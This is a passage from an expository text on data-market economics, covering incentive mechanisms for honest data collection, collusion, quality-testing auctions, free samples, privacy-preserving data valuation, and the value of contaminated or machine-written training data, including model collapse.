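Keran Chen and colleagues prove that no mechanism in this setting can make collecting data and reporting it honestly each contributor's best choice regardless of what the others do. The proof depends on what happens to Ann when nobody else collects data.

The others may still submit numbers, but the broker can learn nothing about the true mean from them. Ann's expected payment then depends only on her own submission. If she collects real records, that payment may vary with the true mean, which she doesn't know, so she counts on only the lowest amount. She could instead pick any value for the mean and have a computer draw records from a normal distribution centred on it. The broker cannot tell these records from real ones, so her expected payment is at least that lowest amount. Inventing the data is therefore strictly better for her, because she avoids the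 cost of collecting real records.

A strategy that is best whatever the others do must also be best when none of them collects data, so it cannot include collecting data. Peer prediction schemes in which honesty is always best don't contradict this, because they cover people who already have an opinion to report and don't have to collect information before knowing whether the others have.

The second result limits the gains from trade, meaning the buyers' value minus the cost of collection. In the basic version of the market, contributors receive all of these gains as profit because the broker charges each buyer its full value. An honest equilibrium needs at least two people collecting data because, by the argument above, a lone collector would do better to invent the records. The cheapest way to meet this requirement is for the second-cheapest contributor to collect one record and the cheapest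 to collect the rest. Profit therefore cannot exceed the ideal minus the difference between the two lowest costs per record, which is 100 − 0.2 = 99.8 in the example. The broker's mechanism reaches this limit.

Charging each buyer the full value it places on the data means two buyers can pay different prices for identical data. Keran Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which no buyer would prefer another's data and price to its own. Finding the most profitable prices under that condition is computationally hard, so they approximate them.

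### Sellers with no comparable rival

The bound is much more restrictive when two contributors have very different costs than when their costs are similar. If Ben paid 60 per record instead of 1.2, the most he and Ann could earn together would be 41. If he paid more than 101, the check would cost more than the whole trade is worth, and no mechanism of this kind could support honest collection.

The extreme case is a seller with unique data, such as a hospital that runs the only registry for a rare disease. The broker has nothing to compare the registry with, because nobody can collect comparable records at any price. Checking it against a rough substitute could be worse than not checking it. If Ben's patients differ from Ann's by 5 on average, Ann's expected penalty rises by about 2,450 even though both are honest.

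The theorem applies only where the broker learns solely from the submissions. A buyer of a newspaper's archive can compare a few articles with the printed editions. A buyer of sensor data can send someone to watch the sensors. Other buyers can test whether the data meets the quality the seller stated. Chat logs from a bankrupt startup are harder to verify, because the only copy may be the one for sale.

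The argument is also weaker for data that already exists. An owner who has paid for an archive saves nothing by making up data instead, so a flat fee gives the owner no reason to lie, but it also attracts sellers who have no archive.

### Collusion between paid contributors

Ann and Ben can earn much more by agreeing on a number than by being honest. If both submit only fives, the gap between their averages is zero, so Ann receives about 10,098 and Ben 3.41 without collecting any data. The buyers pay about 10,101 for worthless records. Ben's honest profit is only 1, so Ann can easily afford to bribe him.

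It is also an equilibrium for Ann and Ben both to submit fives, since each does best to submit fives if they expect the other to do the same. This is like two reviewers who always say "good", and it pays Ann about a hundred times her honest profit. They may not need to talk to each other if both can look up the same published figure. A cap on payments would limit the damage, but the broker would then have to set a larger penalty or accept weaker incentives.

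Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until everyone has reported, then randomly choosing whose report to compare each one with. They also suggest looking for suspicious patterns and hiring an outside expert when a pattern appears. The reviewers in their setting can fund each other's rewards, so they cannot all gain by colluding, but contributors in the broker market can because their rewards come from buyers.

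Adding contributors costs little in the example. If nine people with Ben's costs each supplied one record and Ann supplied 91, the profit would fall only from 99.8 to 98.2. If the comparison record were drawn at random afterwards, bribing one of the nine would seldom help Ann. The broker would still have to make sure that the nine are different people and that none of them works for Ann.

### Beyond a mean and known costs

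One record is enough to check Ann only because the buyers want to estimate a single number. If they wanted to fit a straight line, which has a slope and a height, one of Ben's records could not reveal a false slope, because lines of every slope pass through any single point. Keran Chen and colleagues expect the number of records needed for checking to grow with the number of quantities to estimate. They also expect both limits to hold for other tasks, but they have not proved it. With twenty unknown quantities and Ben's costs, the check might cost 4 instead of 0.2. Nobody has shown how large the second dataset would have to be for a neural network with billions of parameters.

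Comparing averages also fails for other kinds of data, as the simulations with yes-or-no records showed. Clinton and colleagues use their own penalty to design a market in which one buyer pays several contributors to collect data from any distribution. The buyer must have a published prior and know what a record costs.

The broker would be in serious trouble if it did not know the contributors' costs. Suppose Ben claims that a record costs him 0.9. The broker now believes he is the cheapest contributor and, if it still wants 100 records, asks him for 99. It also bases his penalty on a cost of 0.9, which makes the penalty too low to get him to collect them all. He collects about 86, invents the other 13, and makes a profit of about 81 instead of 1. Keran Chen and colleagues leave for future work the case of contributors who can misstate both their costs and their data.

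## Testing a seller's claims about quality

A buyer who can measure the quality of delivered data can choose a seller based on the sellers' own claims, measure what arrives, and refuse to pay if the data fall short. The buyer does not need a second contributor's data for comparison. Hu and colleagues design an auction that works this way for a buyer who knows neither the cost nor the quality of each seller's samples.

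### An auction for accuracy

A buyer who wants to estimate a number buys n samples, each with noise V, and gets an error of V/n. Its loss is β × V/n plus what it pays, where β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Each seller states a price per sample and a value of V, and the seller's score is the product of the two. The number of samples needed to reach a given error is proportional to V, so a lower score means that accuracy costs less from that seller, and the seller with the lowest score wins.

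The runner-up's score, s₂, and the winner's claimed V then set the terms:

price per sample = s₂ / V

number of samples = √β × V / √s₂

This is the number of samples that minimises the buyer's loss at that price.

Suppose β is 600. Cara can collect samples for 1 each, and her V is 4. Dan's samples cost him 2 each, and his V is 3. Dan has the better data, but if both report honestly, Cara wins with a score of 4 to Dan's 6. The buyer pays her 6/4 = 1.50 per sample and takes 40 samples. She receives 60, spends 40 and earns 20. The buyer's error of 0.1 adds a loss of 60 to the 60 it paid, for a total loss of 120.

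If the buyer already knew both values of V, neither seller could gain by misstating costs. Cara would receive the same payment for any price she quoted below 1.50 and would lose the contract at any price above it. Dan could win by claiming a cost of 1, but the buyer would then pay him 49 for about 37 samples that cost him 73 to collect. As in Vickrey's auction, stating true costs is each seller's best strategy whatever the other bidders do.

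This honesty increases the buyer's loss. If the buyer knew Cara's cost and could buy at that price, it would take 49 samples and lose 98 instead of 120. The difference depends on how close the runner-up is. If Cara had no rival, Hu and colleagues would have the buyer set a ceiling in advance in place of a rival's score. With a ceiling of 12, the buyer would pay her 85 for 28 samples and lose 170.

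In many learning problems, error falls more slowly than 1/n. For these problems, Hu and colleagues keep the same scores and price per sample and change only the number of samples the buyer takes.

### Why sellers exaggerate

The auction stops working when only the sellers know V. The total payment is √(β × s₂), which is 60 in the example whatever V the winner claims, but a winner who claims a lower V has to deliver fewer samples. If Cara claims a V of 2, she sells 20 samples for 60 and earns 40, twice her honest profit. The buyer believes its error is 0.1 when it is 0.2, and the buyer's loss rises from 120 to 180.

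Exaggeration can also let the wrong seller win the contract. If Cara is honest and Dan claims a V of 1.5, his score falls to 3 and he wins. The buyer pays him 49 for about 18 samples, he earns 12, and the buyer loses 147.

### Voiding payment after a lenient test

Hu and colleagues add a test in which the buyer estimates V from the delivered samples and pays nothing if the estimate is worse than the seller's claim. The seller still bears the cost of collecting the samples.

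If the buyer could measure V exactly, this would make honesty the best choice whatever the others do. Cara would lose the 20 she spent if she claimed a V of 2. If she claimed 5, she would be paid the same 60 but have to deliver 50 samples, so she would earn only 10.

A real buyer can only estimate quality, and the estimate will be too low for an honest seller about half the time. If the buyer voided the contract whenever this happened, Cara would spend 40 for an even chance of receiving 60. She would expect to lose 10, so she would stay out of the auction. In general, an honest seller expects a profit only if its chance of passing the test is greater than its score divided by the runner-up's. For Cara, that ratio is two-thirds.

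The buyer therefore subtracts a safety margin from its estimate of V and voids the contract only if the result is still above the claim. With a margin that lets an honest seller pass 95% of the time, Cara expects to earn 17 by telling the truth.

The table shows what Cara can expect from different claims under such a test, if her data are normally distributed. The larger purchase has β = 60,000, which makes the payment 600 instead of 60.

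| Claimed V (true V is 4) | Samples, small purchase | Chance of passing | Expected profit | Samples, large purchase | Chance of passing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 28% | −3 | 200 | 0% | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 68% | 11 | 300 | 3% | −281 |
| 3.5 | 35 | 85% | 16 | 350 | 44% | −86 |
| 4 | 40 | 95% | 17 | 400 | 95% | 170 |
| 4.5 | 45 | 99% | 14 | 450 | 100% | 150 |

In the small purchase, Cara loses almost nothing by exaggerating her quality with a claim of 3.5, and a claim just below 4 earns her slightly more than the truth. In the large purchase, a claim of 3.5 loses her 86, and her best claim is about 4.1, which slightly understates her quality.

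The difference comes from the precision of the test. An estimate of V is typically off by about 22% with 40 samples and about 7% with 400. A lie saves Cara money in proportion to its size, but it escapes notice only if it is small compared with the test's error. That error shrinks as purchases grow, so the lies worth telling become smaller.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. A seller that claims a V slightly above the truth and a price slightly above its cost expects no loss and does nearly as well as it could with any other report, whatever the other sellers bid. The small markup covers the risk of failing the test by bad luck. The most a seller could gain from a different report, relative to the size of the contract, shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), which falls about sevenfold when a purchase grows from 100 samples to 10,000. The buyer's loss approaches what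 it would be if it had known every seller's quality from the start.

The proof assumes that the buyer limits claims to a fixed range. Without this limit, Cara could claim a V of 0.2 in the small purchase and owe the buyer only two samples. Two samples often lie close together by chance, so they would pass the test about a third of the time. She would expect to earn 18 from this absurd claim, more than from an honest one. A minimum order would also prevent this.

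### A trial with image labels

Hu and colleagues tested the auction on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each with labels from many people. In their simulation, a buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with human judgement. Sellers supply photographs and, for each one, the share of their labellers who agreed with the classifier. Quality depends on how many independent labels each photograph has, so sellers state that number instead of V. The buyer converts it into V using 200 photographs with known labels.

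Hu and colleagues simulated ten sellers, each with 2 to 10 labels per photograph and a cost between 0.001 and 0.01. They followed one seller with a cost of 0.0015, gave it 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 labels per photograph, and set β to 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000. For each combination, they calculated the seller's expected profit from every possible claim, averaging over 5,000 random draws of its rivals.

The seller did best to exaggerate as much as it could when there was no test, but to claim slightly less than its true quality when there was one. Hu and colleagues compared a lenient test, which gave the seller a 95% margin, with a strict one that used the buyer's estimate directly. The strict test made the seller understate its quality much more. As β rose, the seller's best claim reached its true quality sooner under the lenient test, and more types of seller found it worthwhile to take part.

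In a similar simulation with normally distributed data, the lenient test made sellers exaggerate slightly, as Cara does in the small purchase, while the strict test again made them understate. A buyer therefore can't assume that any remaining error in a seller's claim will favour the buyer.

Both simulations calculate what a perfectly informed seller should do when its rivals are honest and it reports its own cost truthfully. The image-label simulation also draws the labellers' answers from a statistical model based on CIFAR-10H. Nobody has yet observed real sellers in such an auction.

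### What the test misses

Hu and colleagues treat each seller's quality as fixed, so their test covers false claims about data but not altered data. Suppose Cara collects ten samples and moves each one halfway towards their average. The measured V falls from 4 to 1. She can then claim a V of 1, pass the test 95% of the time, and expect to earn 47. The buyer's error is 0.4 instead of the 0.1 it expects. Because the auction buys everything from one seller, the buyer has no other contributor's records to compare with hers.

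The buyer also has a reason to cheat, because if a seller fails the test, the buyer has already received the samples and owes nothing. A seller would want the contract to fix the test's formula in advance, and perhaps want a third party to apply it.

A single number V can describe an average, but buyers of training data often want several things from a dataset at once, and sellers may not know how useful their data will be for the buyer's task. Hu and colleagues suggest that in these cases the seller could provide a small pilot dataset instead of a number, and the buyer could test whether the full delivery matches it.

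### Free samples

*A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* found that free samples are by far the most common way to let buyers preview a data product. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) ask when sellers have a reason to offer free samples in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*.

In their model, each seller's data are either good, with low variance, or poor, with high variance. Each seller first commits to giving every buyer a certain number of free samples, up to some maximum. It does not yet know how good its data will be for a particular buyer, since the same data can suit one task and not another. When a buyer arrives, it uses the free samples to work out how likely each seller's data are to be good. It then runs an auction much like the one above and buys everything from the seller with the best combination of expected variance and cost. Licences allow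 the buyer to use the free samples only for evaluation, which limits the loss that Arrow's paradox describes.

In this model, a seller with good data may have reason not to show samples, because proof of quality reduces the size of the buyer's order. The number of samples the buyer purchases, and the amount it pays, are proportional to the square root of the variance it expects. Suppose that good data have a variance of 1, poor data have a variance of 4, and 60% of sellers have good data. A buyer with no evidence expects a variance of 2.2, and would buy about a third fewer samples if it knew the seller's data were good.

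This effect grows with the gap in quality. If poor data had a variance of 10,000, the buyer would order 63 times as many samples from an untested seller as from one it knew to be good. Offering samples is also risky for a seller whose data turn out to be poor, because the buyer will probably go elsewhere. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, if the gap in quality is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which no seller offers samples.

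That result depends on the buyer placing a single order. A buyer who suspected the data might be 10,000 times noisier than it hoped would probably ask for a small first batch and decide on the rest after examining that batch. The seller could then not count on a huge order from a buyer who is merely uncertain.

Competition has the opposite effect. For any given gap in quality, if there are enough sellers, they all offer the maximum number of free samples. This is the only equilibrium if the buyer uses this auction.

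A small set of samples can lower the variance a buyer expects only so far. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, the most favourable pair of samples reduces it from 2.2 to 1.75, the most favourable four to 1.23, and the most favourable five to 1.12. If many sellers offer five, the maximum, at least one of them is very likely to have both near-perfect samples and a low cost. A seller that offers four cannot beat that one, however good its data. As more sellers offer five, the chance of winning with four shrinks exponentially, while the profit from offering five shrinks much more slowly, so the seller does better to offer five too.

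Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also simulated markets of two to ten sellers, with a maximum of five free samples and poor data whose standard deviation was 2 to 300 times that of good data. With ten sellers, full disclosure was the only equilibrium they found at any ratio. With few sellers and a very high ratio, no seller offered samples, and in intermediate cases each offered two. With five sellers and a ratio between 140 and 250, both outcomes were equilibria. At a ratio of 140, one good record is worth almost 20,000 poor ones, so honest sellers seem to withhold samples only when they have very few competitors or when the difference in quality is extreme.

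### When sellers choose the samples

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that free samples are random draws from the data for sale, and leave other cases to future work. The assumption matters because a seller with a thousand noisy records can easily find five that lie close together. A buyer shown those five will expect a variance of about 1.12, the lowest estimate that five samples can produce. Every seller can do the same, so the samples no longer separate good data from poor. A buyer who understands this ignores them and goes back to expecting a variance of 2.2. Competition would then lead sellers to offer many free samples from which buyers learn very little.

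The simplest remedy is to stop the seller from choosing which records appear in the preview. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) recommends giving every record the same chance of appearing, for example by shuffling the dataset and taking the first records. A buyer or regulator can then test statistically whether the preview looks like a random draw from the whole dataset, and reject the preview if it doesn't. The test requires access to the rest of the data, so an ordinary buyer can run it only after delivery.

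*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) lets a buyer test, before delivery, whether a small subset chosen by the seller represents the full dataset. The seller first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each record, which hides the record but prevents the seller from changing it later. The seller then names the subset. The buyer picks committed records at random, and for each one the seller must prove that something in the subset closely resembles it. The seller does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the buyer that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

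In their experiments the buyer makes 20 such checks. If a fifth of the dataset were unlike anything in the subset, the seller would have about a 1% chance of passing all 20. If a tenth were unlike it, the chance would be 12%, so a seller could still hide a modest amount of bad data. The checks also test only whether the subset is typical of the dataset, so Wong and colleagues rely on an outside authority to certify that the records are genuine.

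Buyers can also score the whole dataset and rely less on the preview. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which sellers share a few records in advance. The buyer uses these records to train a model that predicts how much any dataset would improve the buyer's classifier, and applies it to the sellers' complete datasets. In one test with eight sellers, some added heavy noise to their images but shared clean ones in advance. These sellers all received negative scores and the honest sellers positive ones, even when most sellers cheated.

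### Scoring data without seeing them

Scoring a complete dataset before a sale seems to require either that the seller give the buyer the data or that the buyer give the seller its model and test data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *SecDVA* that both happen in practice. A seller who has the buyer's model can inflate the score, and a buyer who already has the data no longer has to pay for them.

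Secure multi-party computation lets a buyer and a seller calculate a result together while each keeps its own inputs secret. Suppose one of the seller's numbers is 7. The seller picks a random number, say 23, sends it to the buyer, and keeps −16. These two shares add up to 7, but neither reveals it alone. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares of them, and the two totals are shares of the answer. Real systems use remainders after division by a large fixed number, so that each share looks random.

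Multiplication is harder, because the parties have to exchange messages and use up specially prepared random numbers. Comparing two numbers takes even more work. A neural network performs enormous numbers of both operations, which makes the method slow. Wang and colleagues report that training a network of only four layers this way takes more than three and a half hours, even with a weaker form of security that assumes both parties follow the rules.

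The systems that score data avoid training on them. Tian and colleagues use a predictor instead. Wong and colleagues calculate how varied the records are, how uncertain the buyer's model is about them, and how often it gets them wrong. Wang and colleagues treat the model's output as a linear function of small changes to its parameters, which lets them estimate what training would do. In 18 tests on image data without encryption, the correlation between their scores and a benchmark measure of each dataset's value was always above 0.82. Some rival methods had negative correlations in several of the tests.

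The table gives the times that each group measured.

| System | What it scored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 2,000 small photographs | Up to 5 hours within one country, up to 16 hours across borders, plus preparation |
| Wong and colleagues | 1,000 handwritten digits, for a model cut down to about 4,000 parameters | 45 seconds, or 13 minutes with preparation |
| Wong and colleagues | 1,000 photographs in 100 categories, for a model cut down to 1.7 million parameters | 15 minutes, or 56 minutes with preparation |
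| Wang and colleagues | One batch of data, for a large transformer, the type of network behind current language models | About 2 hours |

The times are not directly comparable, because the groups ran their tests under different conditions. Tian and colleagues simulated an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second. Wong and colleagues ran both parties on a single computer, so their figures leave out network delays. Their largest test exchanged about 1.6 terabytes, which would take three and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. Wang and colleagues simulated a very fast local network. If their batch held 32 images, as in their accuracy tests, processing 5,000 images one batch after another would take about 13 days.

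Wong and colleagues save time by accepting some risk. They score a representative subset of 50 records, reveal the middle part of the buyer's model to the seller, and check only a random selection of the calculations. If a party falsifies 15% of the results, these checks catch it more than 85% of the time. Shrinking the buyer's model also changes the scores. The correlation between the small and original models' scores was about 0.87 and 0.85 for the two easier tasks, but 0.63 for the hardest.

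Their score treats the model's mistakes on a record as a sign that training on that record would improve the model, but a wrongly labelled photograph also produces a mistake. A seller with careless labels might therefore score higher than one with accurate labels, unless the certifying authority checks the labels too.

### Cheaper ways that need more trust

Most of the computation goes into keeping the data secret from everyone. The calculation becomes much simpler if the parties can agree on someone to show the data to. In *ZK-Value* (2026), the sellers and the buyer give their data to a marketplace operator, which calculates the scores and publishes a proof that they follow from the sealed data. The parties have to trust the operator to keep the data secret, but they can use the proof to check the scores.

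Sealed hardware can take the place of an operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. The chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes how people can check this statement before they send their data, for instance to confirm that the program outputs only a trained model and deletes everything else. A buyer and seller could use the same method for a program that outputs only a score.

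Inside the chip, the program works on ordinary numbers, so it can train the buyer's model on the seller's data instead of estimating the effect. Wang and colleagues object that the hardware is expensive, that everyone must trust its manufacturer, and that researchers keep finding new attacks that extract secrets through side effects such as timing or through physical access to the machine.

### Delivering the data that were scored

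A seller could submit good data for scoring and deliver something else. Tian and colleagues prevent this by encrypting the data within the same secure calculation that scores it. The buyer receives the score, an encrypted copy of the scored dataset, and a fingerprint of the key that unlocks it. If the buyer accepts the score, it locks its payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which releases the money only to someone who publishes the key matching that fingerprint. The seller must publish the key to collect the money, and the buyer can then use it to unlock the data, so neither has to go first and trust the other to follow.

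In Wang and colleagues' method, the seller commits to its dataset in advance, and a check during the calculation verifies that the inputs match the commitment. For a 32-megabyte dataset, the check took about two milliseconds. An earlier method took 119 seconds and was much more likely to miss a mismatch. Guarding against a switched dataset therefore now takes a negligible share of the computing time.

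These systems protect buyers from falsified data better than they protect sellers from a falsified test. If the price rises with the score, a buyer gains by submitting a model or test set that makes the data look useless, and secrecy makes this harder for the seller to notice. Wong and colleagues describe a sale that goes through automatically once the score passes a threshold. If the price of such a sale is fixed in advance, a buyer who wants the data has no reason to falsify the test, because a low score would cancel the sale.

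## The value and price of contaminated data

Most datasets for sale contain some bad records, and a buyer has to decide how much less to pay because of them. If a fifth of the records are bad, the dataset may lose a fifth of its value, two-thirds of it or nearly all of it, depending on how the errors arose and what the buyer knows about them.

### Random errors

Suppose a buyer wants to estimate the share of messages that are spam, using labels that a careless contractor flipped at random with probability η. If "spam" counts as +1 and "not spam" as −1, the flips multiply the expected average label by 1 − 2η and leave the scatter of the labels about the same. The buyer can correct the average by dividing it by 1 − 2η, but this also magnifies its random error. For this estimate, each label in the contaminated set is therefore worth about (1 − 2η)² as much as a clean one. With 20% of labels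 flipped, 1,000 labels give about as precise an estimate as 360 clean ones.

Binary labels are worthless at a flip rate of 50%, but at 100% they are as good as clean ones because the buyer can reverse them all.

The formula assumes that the two labels are about equally common. If only 5% of the messages are spam, 1,000 labels with 20% flipped are about as useful as 97 correct ones, because more than four-fifths of the messages labelled "spam" are ordinary.

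The table compares five defects that each affect 200 of 1,000 labels, with the true answers evenly split. The buyer knows how common each defect is but can tell which records have it only when the defect is missing labels.

| Defect | Clean labels that would do the same work |
|---|---|
| Missing labels | 800 |
| Copies of other records, which the buyer fails to remove | 714 |
| Coin tosses in place of judgement | 640 |
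| "No" recorded as "yes" | 429 |
| Flips in both directions | 360 |

Replacing a label with a coin toss does less harm than flipping it, because the coin toss is right half the time. A buyer of 1,000 labels who took 20% off the price for a 20% flip rate would pay for 800 labels and get the equivalent of 360 clean ones.

### One-sided errors

In the fourth row of the table, the buyer can correct for the error because it knows the error rate. If it didn't know the rate, it would estimate the share of "yes" answers at 70% instead of 50%, and its 1,000 labels would be worth about six error-free ones.

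A fault in a few measurements can remove most of a dataset's value. Suppose a seller offers 10,000 samples with a variance of 1, and a faulty instrument recorded 200 of them as 1 too high. This biases the average upward by 0.02. The average's expected squared error is 0.0001 from ordinary scatter plus 0.0004 from the bias, a total of 0.0005. An average of 2,000 clean samples would have the same error, so a fault in 2% of the samples has removed 80% of the value.

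Collecting more samples with the same instrument would hardly help, because more samples reduce random error but not bias. Even a million of these samples would be worth no more than 2,500 clean ones. If the faulty readings had been 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the original 10,000 would have been worth about 9,800 clean ones.

Now suppose the buyer already has 5,000 clean samples, which give it a squared error of 0.00020. If it simply adds the seller's data to its own, the combined average is 0.0133 too high, and the squared error rises to about 0.00024. The purchase has negative value because it increases the buyer's error by about as much as discarding 900 of its own samples would.

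Simple pooling helps only if the squared bias is less than the sum of the two datasets' errors from scatter. Here the squared bias is 0.0004 and that sum is 1/5,000 + 1/10,000, or 0.0003, so pooling makes the estimate worse. A buyer with fewer than about 3,300 clean samples would gain from pooling the same data. One with 1,000 would cut its error from 0.0010 to 0.0004.

The buyer will probably not notice the problem by comparing the two averages, which typically differ by 0.017 through chance alone, so a standard statistical test would detect the bias only about one time in five. The previous section's test of claimed quality measures spread, which the faulty readings raise by only 2%.

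### What disclosure is worth

The same purchase can help or harm the buyer, depending on what the seller tells it. The table assumes that the buyer would pay $1,000 for each reduction of 0.00001 in its squared error.

| What the buyer knows | What it does | Squared error | Value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it trusts the data | Pools all 15,000 samples | 0.00024 | −$4,400 |
| That there is a bias, which could be large | Sets the data aside | 0.00020 | $0 |
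| The size of the bias but not its direction | Gives the seller's average less weight | 0.00014 | $5,700 |
| The size and the direction | Subtracts 0.02 from the seller's average, then pools | 0.00007 | $13,300 |

In the third row, the buyer weights its own average by 5,000 and the seller's by 2,000, the number of clean samples each is equivalent to. The combined estimate has the same error as one from 7,000 clean samples.

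The records are identical in every row, so a true statement about the fault is worth up to $17,800 to this buyer. A seller should therefore be able to charge more for data with a documented defect than for data with an undocumented one, and should be willing to pay to find out what is wrong with its data. If the seller can remeasure some items with an accurate instrument, checking 784 records would estimate the bias to within about 0.005. Subtracting that estimate would make the 10,000 samples worth about 8,000 clean ones instead of 2,000. The audit pays for itself as long as checking a record costs less than collecting about seven new ones.

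A partial disclosure can be worse than none. If 500 readings were faulty and the seller admitted to 200, the buyer would subtract 0.02 from an average that was 0.05 too high and pool the result. The buyer's error would rise from 0.00020 to 0.00047. If buyers can't check such statements, they will discount them, which encourages adverse selection.

### Defects that come with use

Some contamination builds up as people use data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list four kinds: datasets age, attackers plant harmful records, answers to test questions leak into training sets, and preferences leak when a model that judges data favours text from related models. They argue that these effects make data partly rival in practice, since one firm's use of a dataset can make it less useful to others.

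Leaked test answers are an unusual defect because they make a dataset look better than it is. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added copies of a mathematics test to language models' training text. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as well as models trained on clean text. With about a hundred, their scores jumped to the maximum, but they did no better than clean models on altered versions of the test, which shows that the higher scores reflected memorisation rather than skill. Adding fresh text weakened the effect by diluting the copies. A buyer that values datasets by scores on a public test could therefore pay a premium for contaminated data, and would do better to use a private test.

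*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that defective and harmful text can survive standard screening, so a seller's claim to have filtered a dataset does not prove that the dataset is clean.

### Machine-written text

Text written by language models is now the most common possible contaminant in web data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, covering 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

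The share varies widely by source. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal pages. It was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and higher in English than in other languages. A seller that can show where its text came from can therefore give buyers some evidence of how contaminated it is, even if nobody can classify each page. The estimate also counts human text that someone polished with AI, which may be no worse for training than the original.

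Buyers can try to filter out machine-written pages, but the result depends on the detector. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested on several languages caught only 15% of the non-English AI-generated text. Suppose a buyer applies such a detector to a collection that is 76% human-written, and the detector also wrongly rejects 10% of the human-written pages. The buyer discards 11% of the collection, and the human share rises only to 77%. If the detector caught 90% of the machine-written pages instead, the human share would rise to about 97%, but the buyer would discard 29% of the collection.

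### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described how errors accumulate and models drift away from the original data when each generation trains on the output of the last. They called this model collapse, and many people took it as a warning that machine-written text would ruin future models.

Later work found that the outcome depends largely on whether real data keep arriving. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple language model that learns how often each word follows a given context. In each round it trains on n samples, of which a share α is fresh human data and the rest comes from the previous version of the model. Nobody tells the model which is which. For large n, the squared error in round t is approximately

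R(t) = R₀ + (1 − α)² × R(t − 1),

where R₀ is the error from n human samples. Each round adds the ordinary error of a finite sample and inherits part of the previous model's error. If every sample is synthetic, the model inherits all of it, and after ten rounds the error is about eleven times R₀. If half the samples are fresh, it inherits only a quarter, and the error settles at 1.33 times R₀.

The table gives the long-run error as a multiple of R₀. The last column shows the error if the buyer could remove all the machine-written text and train on only the human-written part.

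| Share of fresh human data | Train on everything | Train only on the human part |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.29 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 10 |

Even perfectly filtering out machine-written samples makes the model worse in this setting, because they contain information that earlier models learned from human data missing from the current round. Knowing each sample's source still helps a little. When half the data is fresh, a buyer could lower the error from 1.33 to about 1.24 by weighting the two kinds optimally.

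Bakshi and Chakraborty also show that the error eventually falls to zero if the training set grows each round and the share of fresh data stays above a fixed level. The share can shrink towards zero if the training set grows fast enough. They find that reusing old human data instead of fresh data cannot make the model better than the first version. However, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the old data in the training set limited the damage. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) notes that models in earlier studies collapsed even when each round reused a small part of the original data, and works out the best ratio for mixing in fresh data instead.

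These results are encouraging partly because, in the setting they cover, each version of the model errs by chance in no particular direction, so the synthetic data have no lasting bias. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies the less favourable case, where the synthetic data come from a fixed model that differs from the truth. Training then pulls the new model towards the fixed model's mistakes, and the resulting error grows with the square of the synthetic share. As with the faulty instrument, more data of the same mixture cannot remove this error. The extra samples reduce random error, but the bias may outweigh that gain.

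The source of machine-written text matters for the same reason. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on each other's output. A model collapses if its data can be traced back to an unstable source, such as a group of models that learn only from one another. Even a model trained entirely on another model's output does not collapse if all its sources are stable. A seller of synthetic data should therefore disclose which model generated the data and what that model learned from.

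Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that the public debate has reduced a complicated question to an oversimplified threat. One definition listed in *Context Collapse* (2026) counts any increase in error as collapse, which would include the 6% increase in the first row of the table. Another requires a rapid and critical loss of performance, which happens in the simple model only when there is very little fresh data.

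A third definition concerns rare cases, and it may matter most to buyers of specialist data. A model can keep a low average error while it forgets unusual examples. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) examines this risk in medicine. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, on 5,000 chest X-ray reports, then retrained it over four generations on mixtures with 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% real reports, keeping the total at 5,000 so that only the mixture changed. A hospital that buys reports to improve the detection of rare diseases should pay little for synthetic ones, even if they barely affect the average error.

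The value of the information in machine-written text sets only an upper limit on its price. A buyer can usually generate similar text itself for the cost of running a model, so it has no reason to pay more than that. If a labelling contractor passes off a model's answers as expert work, the buyer overpays even when the answers are accurate.

### Selling clean data to buyers with contaminated data

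*Selling Training Data*, by Huang and colleagues, studies a market where the buyers' data, rather than the seller's, are contaminated, and one seller has clean data that would correct the buyers' mistakes. The seller can offer several versions of its data, each with its own price. It knows how common each kind of buyer is but not which kind a particular buyer is.

In their contamination model, every buyer's classifier starts from the same clean benchmark. It gives the correct label with probability 1 − ε and a label drawn from some other distribution with probability ε. In the simplest version, this distribution does not depend on the correct label, as if annotators had guessed. Each buyer privately knows its own ε and the distribution of its bad labels.

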